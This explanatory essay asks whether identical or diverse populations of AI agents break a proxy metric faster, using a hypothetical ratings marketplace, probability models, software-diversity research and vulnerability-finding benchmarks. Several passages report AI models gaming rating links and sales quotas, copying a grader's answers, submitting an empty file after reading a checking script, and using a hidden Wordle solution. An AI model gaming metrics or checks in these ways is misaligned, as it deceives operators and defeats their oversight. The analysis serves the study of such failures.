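# Do diverse or identical populations of gaming agents break a proxy faster?

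## What does it mean to break a proxy faster?

A proxy, or metric, is a measure that people use in place of a goal that is harder to measure. Schools use exam results as a proxy for learning, and online shops use customer ratings as a proxy for good service. A proxy works as long as it moves together with its goal. It tends to stop working once somebody benefits from a high score, because they then have a reason to look for ways to raise the score without advancing the goal, and such ways nearly always exist. Increasingly, AI agents are looking for them. These agents are programs built on language models that carry out long tasks by themselves, and many of them may be copies of one model. There is no single answer to whether identical or diverse agents break a proxy faster, partly because "faster" can mean several things.

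### A marketplace with 100 sellers

In a hypothetical online marketplace, 100 AI agents sell similar goods. The operator wants buyers to get good service but cannot watch every sale, so it invites buyers to rate the seller from one to five stars and ranks sellers by their average rating. Sellers near the top get most of the orders. A seller can climb the list by shipping on time and settling complaints, as the operator hoped, but also by sending the rating link only to buyers who seem pleased or by posting reviews under invented names. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) lists false reviews and discouraging unhappy reviewers among the ways to attack a rating system. A loophole is any such way of raising the score without improving the service, whether or not anyone has noticed it. An exploit is a loophole that an agent has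 found and uses.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested language models for a similar rating-link trick in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. They told models acting as customer-service agents to end each conversation with a link where the customer could rate them. One simulated customer was friendly and the other belligerent. They measured gaming by how much more often a model left out the link for the belligerent customer than for the friendly one. In another of their eight settings, a model on the last day of the quarter could reach its sales quota only by logging invalid sales, such as a colleague's. Every frontier model in the study gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. Explicitly telling models not to use the exploit brought the rate of gaming in the sales setting close to zero, but operators can only forbid loopholes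 they already know about.

### Goodhart's law

The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for purposes of control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimization, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. Noise in the measure, extreme values or a mistaken idea of cause and effect can produce this collapse without an opponent. In the adversarial form, an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the collapse. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, describes this form as the primary mechanism behind the original law. The score can be written as M = G + X, where G is the quality of service and X is everything else that moves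 the score. The operator sees only M, so an agent that can easily raise X has no need to raise G. The stock example is a bounty on dead cobras that British authorities in India supposedly offered, which led some people to breed cobras.

### Two arguments that point in opposite directions

Goodhart's law doesn't specify how many agents are optimizing the metric or how similar they are. Agents are of the same type if they share a model and a setup, and so tend to find and miss the same loopholes. A uniform population has one type and a mixed population has several.

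A mixed population might break the score first because different searchers look in different places. A loophole that one type would never find may be obvious to another, so 100 varied sellers should find more loopholes than 100 copies of one seller. How many more depends on how much their searches overlap, which a simple model of parallel search can estimate. They also have a reason to spread out. Manheim points out that agents that do not coordinate will usually find it easier and more rewarding to manipulate something that the others are not manipulating yet. Even small exploits can be enough. In one of Manheim's models, each agent pushes on a different variable, too weakly to do any harm alone, but the system fails when the sum of the pushes crosses a threshold.

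Some evidence suggests that models differ in this respect. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models the same multi-step computer tasks, all of which had honest solutions, and found exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The exploits also varied. In one run, OpenAI's o3 came across a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script, saw that it never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file with plausible-looking results. Those two runs came from different tasks, so they don't show that either model would have missed the other's exploit. The difference in rates matters more for the marketplace, because the first exploit in a mixed population can come from whichever type is most inclined to game, while a uniform population depends on a single type, which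 may game often or hardly at all.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, model a long line of agents who choose in turn between two options, each taking the one with the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, everyone who sees that record may drop it for good. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough run, several groups with separate records identify the better option more often than one group with a shared record. If the better option is a loophole, separate groups are less likely to give up on it because it happened to fail at the first few tries. This benefit comes from keeping records separate rather than from using different kinds of agents, since the groups differ only in what they have seen. One hundred copies of a single AI model, working without contact, would get the same benefit, but they would still have no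 way around a blind spot that they all share.

The opposing case is that a population of copies can take a score from sound to gamed almost at once, without a few early cases to warn the operator. Copies have the same training, so whatever leads one of them to an exploit is likely to lead the rest there too, as when several people run one model over the same code and report the same bug. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, shows how abrupt the change can be. It reports that o3 gamed the scoring in 0.7% of runs across one suite of tasks, but in every run of one task from another suite. At those rates, a population of 100 copies would contain on average less than one cheat in the first suite and 100 on that one task. METR suggests as one explanation that the model could read the whole scoring function in the second suite. Sellers on a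 marketplace also usually know quite well how their score is calculated.

Copies also seem to be bad at spreading out, which weakens Manheim's point for them. In the coordination games of *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), language models made more similar choices than humans did when they had no incentive either way. They were far better than humans at settling on the same action, but far worse at choosing different actions when that was rewarded. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adds that homogeneous agents can respond in sync to information they all receive. A change in the marketplace's rating rules would be such information, since it reaches all 100 sellers on the same day.

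Brand names are a poor guide to whether an operator's population of agents is diverse or identical. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak models from the same company. A marketplace with sellers from ten companies may therefore have far fewer than ten types of agent.

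### Four things that "faster" can mean

The two arguments are less opposed than they look, because they concern different clocks. An operator could start a stopwatch on the day the marketplace opens and stop it at any of these moments:

- when some agent finds the first exploit;
- when the agents between them have found most of the loopholes (coverage, the share of loopholes found, passes one half);
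- when half of the agents use some exploit (saturation, the share of agents exploiting, reaches one half);
- when the score no longer tracks the goal.

The readings can give different answers, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the score has ten equally profitable loopholes. In the uniform marketplace, one of the 100 copies finds a loophole on day 20 and the rest follow over the next two days, but all of them miss the other nine loopholes. The mixed marketplace has ten types with ten sellers each. One type finds a loophole on day 5, and every ten days after that another type finds a different one. All ten sellers of a type start exploiting their loophole together, and no type copies another.

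| Stopwatch stops when | Uniform marketplace | Mixed marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| an agent finds the first exploit | day 20 | day 5 |
| the agents have found most loopholes | never | day 55 |
| half of the agents exploit | day 21 | day 45 |
| the score no longer tracks service | depends on the exploit | depends on how buyers use the score |

The mixed population wins the first two races and loses the third by more than three weeks. Different figures would change these gaps, and a uniform population made up of copies of an especially inventive model could win all three.

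*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) also reports a delay between a first find and general use. Models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory of the earlier games and a hidden copy of the solution that they could access. They often played several games before first using the copy, and after that they almost always used it again. If sellers behave the same way, saturation will rarely fall by itself once it has risen.

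The last row of the table needs more explanation, because a score can survive a good deal of gaming or fail with very little. Suppose that service quality varies between sellers with standard deviation σ, that an exploit adds b stars to a seller's average, and that a share s of the sellers use it, good and bad alike. The correlation between score and quality is then

σ / √(σ² + b²·s(1 − s)).

If b is twice σ, the correlation falls from 1 to about 0.86 when a tenth of the sellers exploit and to about 0.71 when half do. It returns to 1 when all of them do, because the exploit then inflates every score by the same amount and leaves the order unchanged. A uniform population that adopts such an exploit within two days disturbs the ranking only for those two days, though it would ruin a rule that admits every seller above four stars.

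Withholding the rating link from unhappy buyers is different, because it removes the ratings that separated poor sellers from good ones. If all 100 sellers do it, every average drifts towards five stars and the order becomes largely random. In that case the uniform marketplace's score has broken by day 22. The mixed marketplace's score may have broken much earlier, on day 5, if buyers look only at the first ten places and the ten sellers with an exploit have taken them. An operator who cares about the whole list would say the mixed marketplace's score broke weeks later.

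### The debate over monoculture

A monoculture is a domain in which most agents rely on the same model or algorithm. Its critics, who mostly have hiring and lending in mind, worry that an applicant rejected by one employer's algorithm will be rejected by the same algorithm everywhere else, and that all decision-makers will make the same mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent evaluators would.

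Hedden and Raghavan defend monoculture against most of these objections. They argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. They concede that many independent algorithms gather more information than one of equal quality, but add that a single algorithm can combine the many and do as well or better, if someone is willing to build it. They also argue that a single algorithm makes gaming more attractive, because a trick that works on it works on every employer instead of only one. But they note that an applicant facing many employers may still prefer to game one of them thoroughly, and that an average over many algorithms is hard to game.

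Nearly all of this concerns agents who judge. On the marketplace, the agents are being evaluated, and sellers aim at the same score whether their population is uniform or mixed, so the argument about one big target does not separate the two. The point about information does carry over, but here the effect is harmful, because the wider exploration that helps employers find better candidates helps sellers find more loopholes.

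### Software flaws as evidence about loopholes

Direct records of who found which loophole, and when, are scarce, since an agent that profits from an exploit has reason to keep quiet about it. Software security flaws are much better documented. Finders report them, maintainers confirm them, and researchers can count how many flaws a group found and how often two finders found the same one. Gaming a proxy also has the same structure as exploiting a software flaw. An attacker who feeds a program an input its programmers never considered, and a seller who sends the rating link only to happy buyers, both follow a rule as written but defeat its purpose. Bruce Schneier, who writes on computer security, made the comparison in *New Book* (2022), on the blog Schneier on Security. He defines a hack as something that a system permits but that its designers neither anticipated nor wanted. In the tax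 code, the vulnerabilities are loopholes and the exploits are avoidance strategies.

If software vulnerabilities and regulatory loopholes have the same structure, skill at finding one should carry over to the other. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) makes that inference. Mozilla had used Anthropic's Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and Schneier expects such models to be equally effective on tax codes and other regulations. He allows that many of the tricks will not work until lawyers and accountants have sorted through them. The comparison is loose in this respect, because a crash or a stolen password confirms that a software flaw is real, but it may take a court to decide whether a tax scheme works.

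It is looser still because a score can be gamed by degrees. An attacker usually either gets into a system or does not, but a seller can withhold the link from one angry buyer in ten or from all of them, so Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had to measure the behaviour as a difference between two rates. A count of flaws found is therefore good evidence about the first two stopwatches but much weaker evidence about when a score stops tracking its goal.

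Proxies also differ in how quickly they can be repaired. Software vendors can patch a flaw in days, though Schneier on Security notes that many systems never get the patch. Amending a tax code generally takes years, with lobbyists working against the change, and the carried-interest loophole in American tax law has survived decades of attempts to close it. Many metrics fall in between. The marketplace's operator could rewrite its rating rules in a week, but a school system cannot replace its exams mid-year. When repair is slower, each exploit works for longer and more loopholes can be open at once.

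## Why would different searchers find more loopholes than identical ones?

Different searchers waste less effort than identical ones on rediscovering the same loopholes. Basic probability theory shows how much this matters and when it makes no difference.

### One loophole and several searchers

In one week, two agents looking for ways to raise their scores might each have a 20% chance of noticing a particular loophole in the marketplace's rating rules, such as the option of sending the rating link only to happy buyers. If they search independently, both miss it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If one agent instead has a 40% chance and the other has no chance, the average is still 20%, but both miss it with probability 0.6 × 1 = 0.60. The equal pair does worse because both agents find the loophole in 4% of weeks, and the second find adds nothing.

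For N searchers with chances p₁ to p_N and an average chance p̄, the probability that they all miss obeys

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N) ≤ (1 − p̄)^N.

The right-hand side is the probability that N equal searchers would all miss. The inequality holds because the geometric mean of non-negative numbers never exceeds their ordinary average. If the average chance stays the same, differences between searchers can only help the group find the loophole. The gain may be small. Two searchers with chances of 10% and 30% both miss with probability 0.63, compared with 0.64 if each has a 20% chance.

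The effect can be much larger when the chances are uncertain. Nobody knows beforehand how likely a given AI model is to notice a given loophole, and whatever the chance is, all copies of the model share it. Call this unknown chance P, and write E for an average over its possible values. For N copies, the probability that they all miss obeys

E[(1 − P)^N] ≥ (1 − E[P])^N.

Copies therefore miss the loophole at least as often as N unrelated searchers with the same average chance of finding it. This follows from Jensen's inequality. The graph of (1 − P)^N against P bends upwards, so the average of (1 − P)^N over several values of P is at least its value at the average P.

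Suppose P, the chance that each copy finds a loophole, is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. Ten copies would all miss about 50% of the time, while ten unrelated searchers with a chance of 0.2 each would all miss only about 11% of the time. The copies do worse because every attempt fails if P is 0, and if P is 0.4, the first few attempts usually succeed and the rest add little. One copy's failure therefore makes it more likely that the others will fail too.

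### Ten loopholes and 100 agents

Now suppose the rating rules contain ten loopholes and 100 agents search for them. Each type of agent has a 0.2 probability of being able to see any given loophole, independently of the other loopholes and the other types, so each type has eight blind spots on average. An agent that can see a loophole has a 0.1 chance of finding it each day.

If all 100 agents are copies, then on the first day they will almost certainly find every loophole their type can see. The chance that all of them miss a given visible loophole is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. The uniform population therefore finds about two loopholes on average and has hardly anything left to find on later days.

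With five types of 20 agents each, a type misses a given loophole on the first day with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9^20 ≈ 0.824. The 0.8 is the chance that the type cannot see the loophole, and the second term is the chance that the type can see it but none of its 20 agents finds it that day. All five types miss the loophole with probability 0.824^5 ≈ 0.38, so the mixed population finds about 6.2 of the ten loopholes on average that day.

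The mixed population gets this result without making more finds. If repeat finds count, both populations make 100 × 10 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 20 finds on average. The copies' finds fall on two loopholes, about ten each, while the five types' finds are spread over about six loopholes, roughly three each.

| Types | Agents of each type | Loopholes found after one day, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.0 |
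| 2 | 50 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 20 | 6.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 5 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 8.7 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few types. Going from one type to five adds more than four loopholes, but going from 20 types to 100 adds only about half a loophole.

The number of loopholes a uniform population finds depends heavily on luck, which the averages don't show. With probability 0.8^10, or about 11%, its one type sees none of the ten loopholes, and then 100 copies will never find an exploit. The type also has a 3% chance of seeing five or more. With five types, the chance that nobody sees any loophole falls to about 1 in 70,000. An operator should therefore expect the first exploit almost immediately from a mixed population, but might never see one from a uniform population.

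A mixed population's advantage also grows as the search becomes more thorough. With only five agents in the marketplace, five copies would find 0.8 loopholes on the first day and five agents of different types would find just under 1.0. The gap is small because five copies rarely have time to repeat each other's finds.

### Programs that fail together

Software engineers worked out the same mathematics in the 1980s while studying programs that must hardly ever fail, such as those that control aircraft or shut down nuclear reactors. One way to make such programs more reliable is N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. If versions failed independently, two that each fail once in a thousand runs would fail together only once in a million.

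Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is too optimistic. They imagined a large population of programmers and wrote θ(x) for the proportion whose program would fail on input x. If an engineer picks two programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that users supply, the chance of a joint failure is

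E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is what we would get if failures were independent, and the variance is the excess over that. The variance is zero only if every input that occurs in use is equally likely to trip up a programmer. Eckhardt and Lee point out that choosing the versions independently does not make their failures independent. Programs written by teams that never speak to each other will still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others.

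In gaming, the input corresponds to a loophole, and a failing program corresponds to a searcher that misses it. The chance that N randomly chosen programs all fail is E[θ^N], which is at least (E[θ])^N. This is the same inequality as for copies, with θ in place of 1 − P, but here P varies because some loopholes are harder to find than others, whoever is looking. Ten companies could build ten AI models without any contact, and the models would still miss many of the same obscure loopholes.

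To see the size of this effect, suppose that in the ten-loophole example no type can see five of the loopholes, and each type sees each of the other five with probability 0.4. The average probability is still 0.2, but however long they search, five types will find about 4.6 loopholes on average, compared with 6.7 if all ten were equally hard to see.

Unlike loophole searchers, the software versions vote, so a wrong majority can outvote a correct minority. Eckhardt and Lee therefore had to ask whether adding versions could make a system worse. A population looking for loopholes needs only one success, so adding a searcher never lowers its coverage.

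Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. If θ_A and θ_B are the failure rates under methods A and B, a program from each method will both fail with probability

E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is large if both methods struggle with the same inputs. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, in which case the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood and Miller show that diverse methods make several versions less likely to fail at once. By the same reasoning, two AI models add most to each other's coverage when each readily finds loopholes the other overlooks.

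*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports clear evidence that several diverse versions of a program are more reliable than one, but no agreement on how much more, and notes that dependence between versions is difficult to measure. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. Something similar could happen if developers all trained their AI models on the same collection of known exploits. Each model would find more loopholes, but the other models would also find a larger share of them.

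### When a mixed population has no advantage

All these comparisons hold average ability constant, but nothing in a real marketplace keeps it constant. If one type of agent is more likely than any other to find each loophole, replacing any of its copies with another type lowers the chance of finding each one. A uniform population of that type then beats every mixed population of the same size.

In the ten-loophole example, 100 copies of the best type would match the five types only if the best type could see each loophole with probability 0.62, about three times the probability for each of the others. Adding weaker agents can also help when the type that is best on average is not best on every loophole. Suppose 100 copies can see six loopholes, and a weak type can see only a seventh. Replacing 20 copies with 20 weak agents barely reduces the chance of finding the original six, since 80 copies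 are still plenty, and the weak agents will probably find the seventh on the first day.

A mixed population also has no advantage if its types share their blind spots. If all five types can see only the same two loopholes, they will find only those two, just as 100 identical agents would. *The Power of Diversity over Large Solution Spaces* proves that, under some conditions, two agents with limited ability can solve a problem that neither could solve alone, but that a team of any size may fail if its agents are not creative enough. How much the blind spots of actual AI models overlap has to be measured.

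### The Hong-Page theorem

Hong and Page (2004) make a bolder claim about diversity in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They argue that a randomly chosen group can beat a group of the individually best solvers. If this carried over to gaming, a mixed population of mediocre agents could find more loopholes than a population of the most capable agents.

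Most of their evidence comes from a simulation. They placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent has three different numbers between 1 and 12, which are the distances it can look ahead clockwise. An agent with the numbers 1, 4 and 11 looks one point ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then looks four points ahead, then eleven, and keeps cycling through its numbers until none of them leads to a higher value. In a group, the agents take turns, each starting where the previous one stopped, until none can find a higher value.

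Hong and Page ranked all possible agents by their average score, then compared the ten best with ten drawn at random. Over 50 trials, the ten best reached an average value of 92.56 as a group, and the random ten reached 94.53. The best agents had similar numbers, so they got stuck at the same points. With groups of 20, the gap shrank to less than one point, partly because the group of best agents became more varied. When agents could choose numbers up to 20, the gap between groups of ten widened to about 2.6 points.

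To explain the result, Hong and Page proved a theorem about a pool of agents looking for the single best solution to a problem. They assumed that:

- an agent never moves to a worse solution, and stays where it has stopped if it searches again from there;
- no agent finds the best solution from every starting point;
- wherever one agent gets stuck short of the best solution, some other agent in the pool can improve on it;
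- one agent is better on average than all the others.

The theorem compares two groups of the same size. One contains the top performers from a very large number of agents drawn from the pool, where the same agent can be drawn repeatedly. The other is drawn from the pool at random. With probability one, there are group sizes for which the random group does better. A large random group will almost certainly include every kind of agent, so it never gets stuck short of the best solution. The top performers from a large enough draw are all copies of the best agent, which sometimes gets stuck.

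### Thompson's criticism

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) called the theorem trivial and its application a misuse of mathematics. Page had written that the claim was as true as 1 + 1 = 2 and had advised employers hiring from a large pool of smart people to seek out different kinds of people. Thompson replied that the theorem does not apply to hiring, because its proof depends on having identical copies of the same problem solver.

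Thompson illustrates the proof with six agents, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will very probably turn up each agent at least once. Ten thousand throws will turn up the best agent far more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" are fifty copies of one agent. Under the theorem's assumptions, fifty copies do as well as one. The comparison is therefore between all six agents working together, who are assumed to always succeed, and one agent working alone, who is assumed to sometimes fail. Thompson also found an error in the statement of the theorem. If two solutions can have the same value, an agent may move from one to the other without improving anything, and the theorem can fail.

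Thompson repeated the simulation and got the same result as Hong and Page, but disputed the explanation. Hong and Page measured the diversity of two agents by comparing their three numbers position by position and counting the differences. When Thompson built groups with the highest possible diversity on this measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. Thompson concluded that the benefit came from randomness, which often improves algorithms, not diversity.

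### Replies and later simulations

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, defended the simulation but not the slogan that diversity trumps ability. They regard Thompson's correction to the theorem as minor, and note that Page's 2007 book had already added an assumption that fixes the problem. In their simulations, nine random agents averaged 94.82 and the nine best averaged 92.53. The random group won on 97.6% of 1,000 random landscapes, each an assignment of values to the points on the circle.

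Grim and colleagues also answered the argument about randomness. The measure of diversity that Thompson borrowed counts the agents (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although they use the same three steps in another order. A group with maximum diversity on this measure may therefore have few different steps. When Grim and colleagues chose groups to include as many different steps as possible, those groups significantly outperformed random ones. Daniel Singer, a co-author, also argued in a separate 2019 paper that diverse groups clearly beat random ones on some measures of diversity. This settles the point against Thompson fairly well, since random groups succeed because they happen to cover many different steps, and groups chosen deliberately can cover more.

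The claim about ability held up less well. On Hong and Page's random landscapes, an agent can't use the value of one point to predict the values of neighbouring points. An agent that does well on one landscape has no particular advantage on the next, so the "best" agents are the luckiest. Grim and colleagues made the landscapes smoother by setting values only at scattered points and drawing straight lines between them. Once these points were more than about four steps apart on average, groups of the best agents did slightly better than random groups. Success on one landscape now also predicted success on another, so it made more sense to call the best agents experts.

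Other changes reversed the result again. Random groups regained the lead when agents could use any numbers up to 24 and there were about eight steps between the fixed points, because a group of similar experts then covered a smaller part of the range. Random groups also did better in a "tournament", where all agents search at once and then continue from the best point any of them has found. Having the best agents helped more than variety in small groups, but less in large ones. Groups with both experts and random agents often beat groups of either kind alone.

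Later critics were harsher. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) changes the theorem's assumptions to allow what it presents as a fair comparison, without clones, and derives a theorem in which ability trumps diversity. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models give no reliable evidence of when it does. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson reads the result more modestly, as showing that choosing the best individuals does not always produce the best team, a claim that none of the criticism refutes.

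### What carries over to loopholes

Thompson's objection to clones has much less force when the searchers are AI agents. An employer cannot hire fifty copies of one applicant, but 100 sellers can easily run 100 copies of one model. If each seller independently chooses the model at the top of a leaderboard, they will recreate Hong and Page's group of the best. Thompson remarks that ten copies of an algorithm told to paint a house would all paint the same wall, while ten people probably would not. This is a good reason not to apply the theorem to people, but a uniform population of agents does waste effort in much this way.

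This picture understates what copies of a language model can find, though. The output of such models is usually partly random, so a second copy may find a loophole that the first one missed. Hong and Page's agents always take the same path from the same starting point, so another copy adds nothing. The ten-loophole example lies between these cases in a sense, because additional copies help until they have found every loophole that their type can find.

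Two other assumptions fit loopholes poorly. Hong and Page assume that whenever one agent is stuck, some other agent can improve on its solution, which in effect rules out a blind spot shared by the whole pool. An operator can't be sure that this is true of a real pool. Their agents also differ very little in ability. In a typical run, the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so replacing the best agents with random ones sacrificed little ability. The models that Thaman tested differed far more in how often they gamed, so replacing a model that often games with one that never does could easily reduce the pool's ability to find loopholes by more than the added variety increases it.

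Hong and Page's agents also work as a team, each starting from the best solution so far. Competing sellers have no reason to work together this way, so the probability model of separate searchers, which does not require cooperation, is a better guide to the marketplace.

*Ability and Diversity of Skills* (Geller and Misiurewicz, 2023) presents a model of this kind, partly in response to Hong and Page. Each agent has some strength in each of n skills, and each problem can be solved with some of those skills but not others. The chances of failure multiply, as they do for independent searchers. If a skill is the ability to use one particular loophole, and a problem is a metric with some of its possible loopholes open, the model applies directly to the first exploit.

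Suppose there are 20 possible loopholes. In one pair of agents, each agent has a strength of 0.7 on the same two loopholes. In a more varied pair, each agent has a strength of only 0.5 but covers a different two. If just one of the 20 loopholes is open, chosen at random, the varied pair exploits it 10% of the time and the stronger pair 9.1% of the time. If all 20 are open, the stronger pair finds an exploit 99% of the time and the varied pair 94%. In their own examples, Geller and Misiurewicz also find that diversity matters more on hard problems and ability matters more on easy ones, although they caution that real situations may not fit the model. If the model does fit, variety among the sellers matters most to an operator who has already closed nearly all the loopholes.

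## Do mixed groups find more flaws than uniform ones in practice?

Mixed groups of AI models usually find more software flaws than uniform groups, but their lead over the best single model is small when both get the same number of attempts. Many published comparisons don't keep the number equal. Three models that scan a program once each will nearly always find more flaws than one model that scans it once. Three scans by the same model would also find more, so such a comparison can't show whether the gain came from using different models or from scanning more times.

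### Ten models and 95 known flaws

*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test with equal budgets. The researchers all worked for or were affiliated with AISLE, which sells AI systems for finding vulnerabilities. They had ten inexpensive models look for 95 flaws that AISLE's own system had already found in eight open-source projects, including OpenSSL and curl, and counted how many the models found. Five of the models were open-weight, and the other five were small or fast models from OpenAI and Google.

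For each flaw, a model received the project's source code from before the flaw was fixed and a list of one to seven files to analyse, including the one with the flaw. It did not receive the flaw's description or the later fix. It could report up to five findings per pass, and further model calls then discarded the weak ones. A larger model, GPT-5.6 terra, compared the remaining findings with the known flaw without being told which model had made them. A finding counted only if it identified the same code path, root cause, attack condition and impact. Each of the ten models made eight passes over all 95 flaws, four with a short security briefing on the code and four without, for a total of 7,600 runs.

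Four passes by one model found roughly 12 to 20 more flaws than one pass, so repetition alone helped a lot. To test whether variety helped further, Simecek and colleagues took one pass from each of the four leading models and averaged the result over all 256 ways of choosing those passes.

| Four passes by | Flaws found with briefing | Flaws found without briefing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 luna | 65 | 65 |
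| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 58 | 57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56 | 53 |
| each of the four models once | 68.0 | 68.2 |

The mixed group found three more flaws than the best uniform group. Compared with the average of the four uniform groups, it found about eight more with the briefing and ten more without it. The relevant comparison depends on how a population becomes uniform. A mixed population would have little advantage over 100 marketplace sellers who all chose the strongest model, but a much larger one over sellers who all use a middling model because it came with their sales software.

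Three of the four passes in the mixed group came from models weaker than GPT-5.6 luna, so variety more than made up for the lost ability. But the mixed group led by only three flaws out of 95, and Simecek and colleagues call this comparison exploratory. The lead is slightly larger when groups are compared by cost instead of number of passes. Twelve passes spread over three inexpensive models found 70 flaws and cost about half as much as four passes from GPT-5.6 luna.

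Ten models each made four passes with the briefing, and together the forty passes found 84 of the 95 flaws. We can learn little about the effect of variety from this total, because no single model made forty passes for comparison.

The 11 flaws that every model missed are more informative. If the ten models had missed flaws independently, each at its own measured rate, the chance of all ten missing even one of the 95 flaws would have been about 3%. All ten models also found the same 21 flaws, whereas independence would predict fewer than one such flaw. Eckhardt and Lee's point about independently written programs therefore holds for AI models too, since some flaws are hard for all of them. Nine of the 11 missed flaws were in C projects, where Simecek and colleagues speculate that the evidence for a flaw often lies outside the files the model is reading.

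The true share of common blind spots is probably larger, because an AI system found all 95 flaws in the benchmark, which therefore excludes any that no language model can find. On the other hand, all ten models used the same prompts and review process. Competing sellers would also differ in their tools and instructions, which might make their searches overlap less.

### When one model is better at everything

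Mixing models can also reduce the number of flaws found. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave three models the files containing six bugs linked to Anthropic's Mythos model, in systems such as FreeBSD and the video software FFmpeg. Each model had three attempts at each bug. GPT-5.5 found a FreeBSD bug in all three attempts and an FFmpeg bug in two. Claude Opus 4.7 found the FreeBSD bug once and no others, and Kimi K2 found none.

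Three attempts by GPT-5.5 covered two bugs. One attempt by each of the three models would have covered 1.67 on average, because GPT-5.5 would always have found the FreeBSD bug but the FFmpeg bug only two times out of three, and the other two models would have added nothing. This is a counterexample, but six bugs are too few to support a general rule. The models may also have been badly matched, since David and Gervais list their Claude Opus 4.7 under an identifier for Claude Opus 4 from May 2025.

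In other tests, the ranking of models changes from bug to bug. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced a bug in the operating system OpenBSD in all three runs of a test by the security company Vidoc, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. AISLE found that the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b could reconstruct the published attack on this bug in a single run, while Qwen3 32B, which had done well on a FreeBSD bug, judged the OpenBSD code safe. A mixed group has a clear advantage under these conditions because nobody can know beforehand which model will be best for the next bug.

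### Three models with one finding in common

The software security vendor Echo reported much less overlap in November 2026. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search three widely used open-source projects with the same search framework. The models produced 446 findings. After Echo removed repeats, false positives, documented behaviour and problems that an attacker could not reach, 121 distinct potential issues remained. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

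The three models made 143 finds, or about 48 each on average, counting an issue once for every model that found it. Together they found about 2.5 times as many distinct issues as the average model did alone, close to the factor of three they would have reached with no overlap. No model led on all three projects. GLM-5.3 was the least reliable at judging what an attacker could exploit, but it still found validated issues that the other two missed.

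These figures exaggerate the value of variety because they compare three searches with one, and a second search by the same model can also turn up new findings. *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* (Markovic, 2026) describes results from Contrast Security, another vendor. Contrast reported that three AI scanners agreed on only 5% of their findings in the same code, but also that one scanner, run three times, reproduced only 17% of its own. Much of the disagreement between Echo's models may therefore be due to chance.

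Many of the 121 issues are also unconfirmed. Echo ran automated tests that tried to exploit the 55 issues the models rated High or Critical, and the tests confirmed 31 at High severity. False alarms would tend to inflate the number of issues found by only one model, because two models are less likely to make the same mistake than to notice the same real flaw.

Some of the differences also reflect judgement more than search. In one package, GLM-5.3 rated an issue Critical and Claude Mythos 5.1 rated it High, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which had evidently noticed the issue too, classed it as documented behaviour rather than a flaw. Similarly, two agents scored on customer ratings may both notice that they can withhold the rating link from angry customers, but only one may treat this as an opportunity.

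### Bug bounties, fuzzers and the AI Cyber Challenge

Security researchers valued variety long before language models could find flaws. In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders for each flaw they report. Maillart and colleagues (2017) found that a researcher's chance of finding another flaw in the same programme falls quickly. This gives researchers a reason to move on to newer programmes, and companies a reason to attract as many researchers as possible. But newcomers bring fresh effort as well as different skills, so this finding does not isolate the effect of variety.

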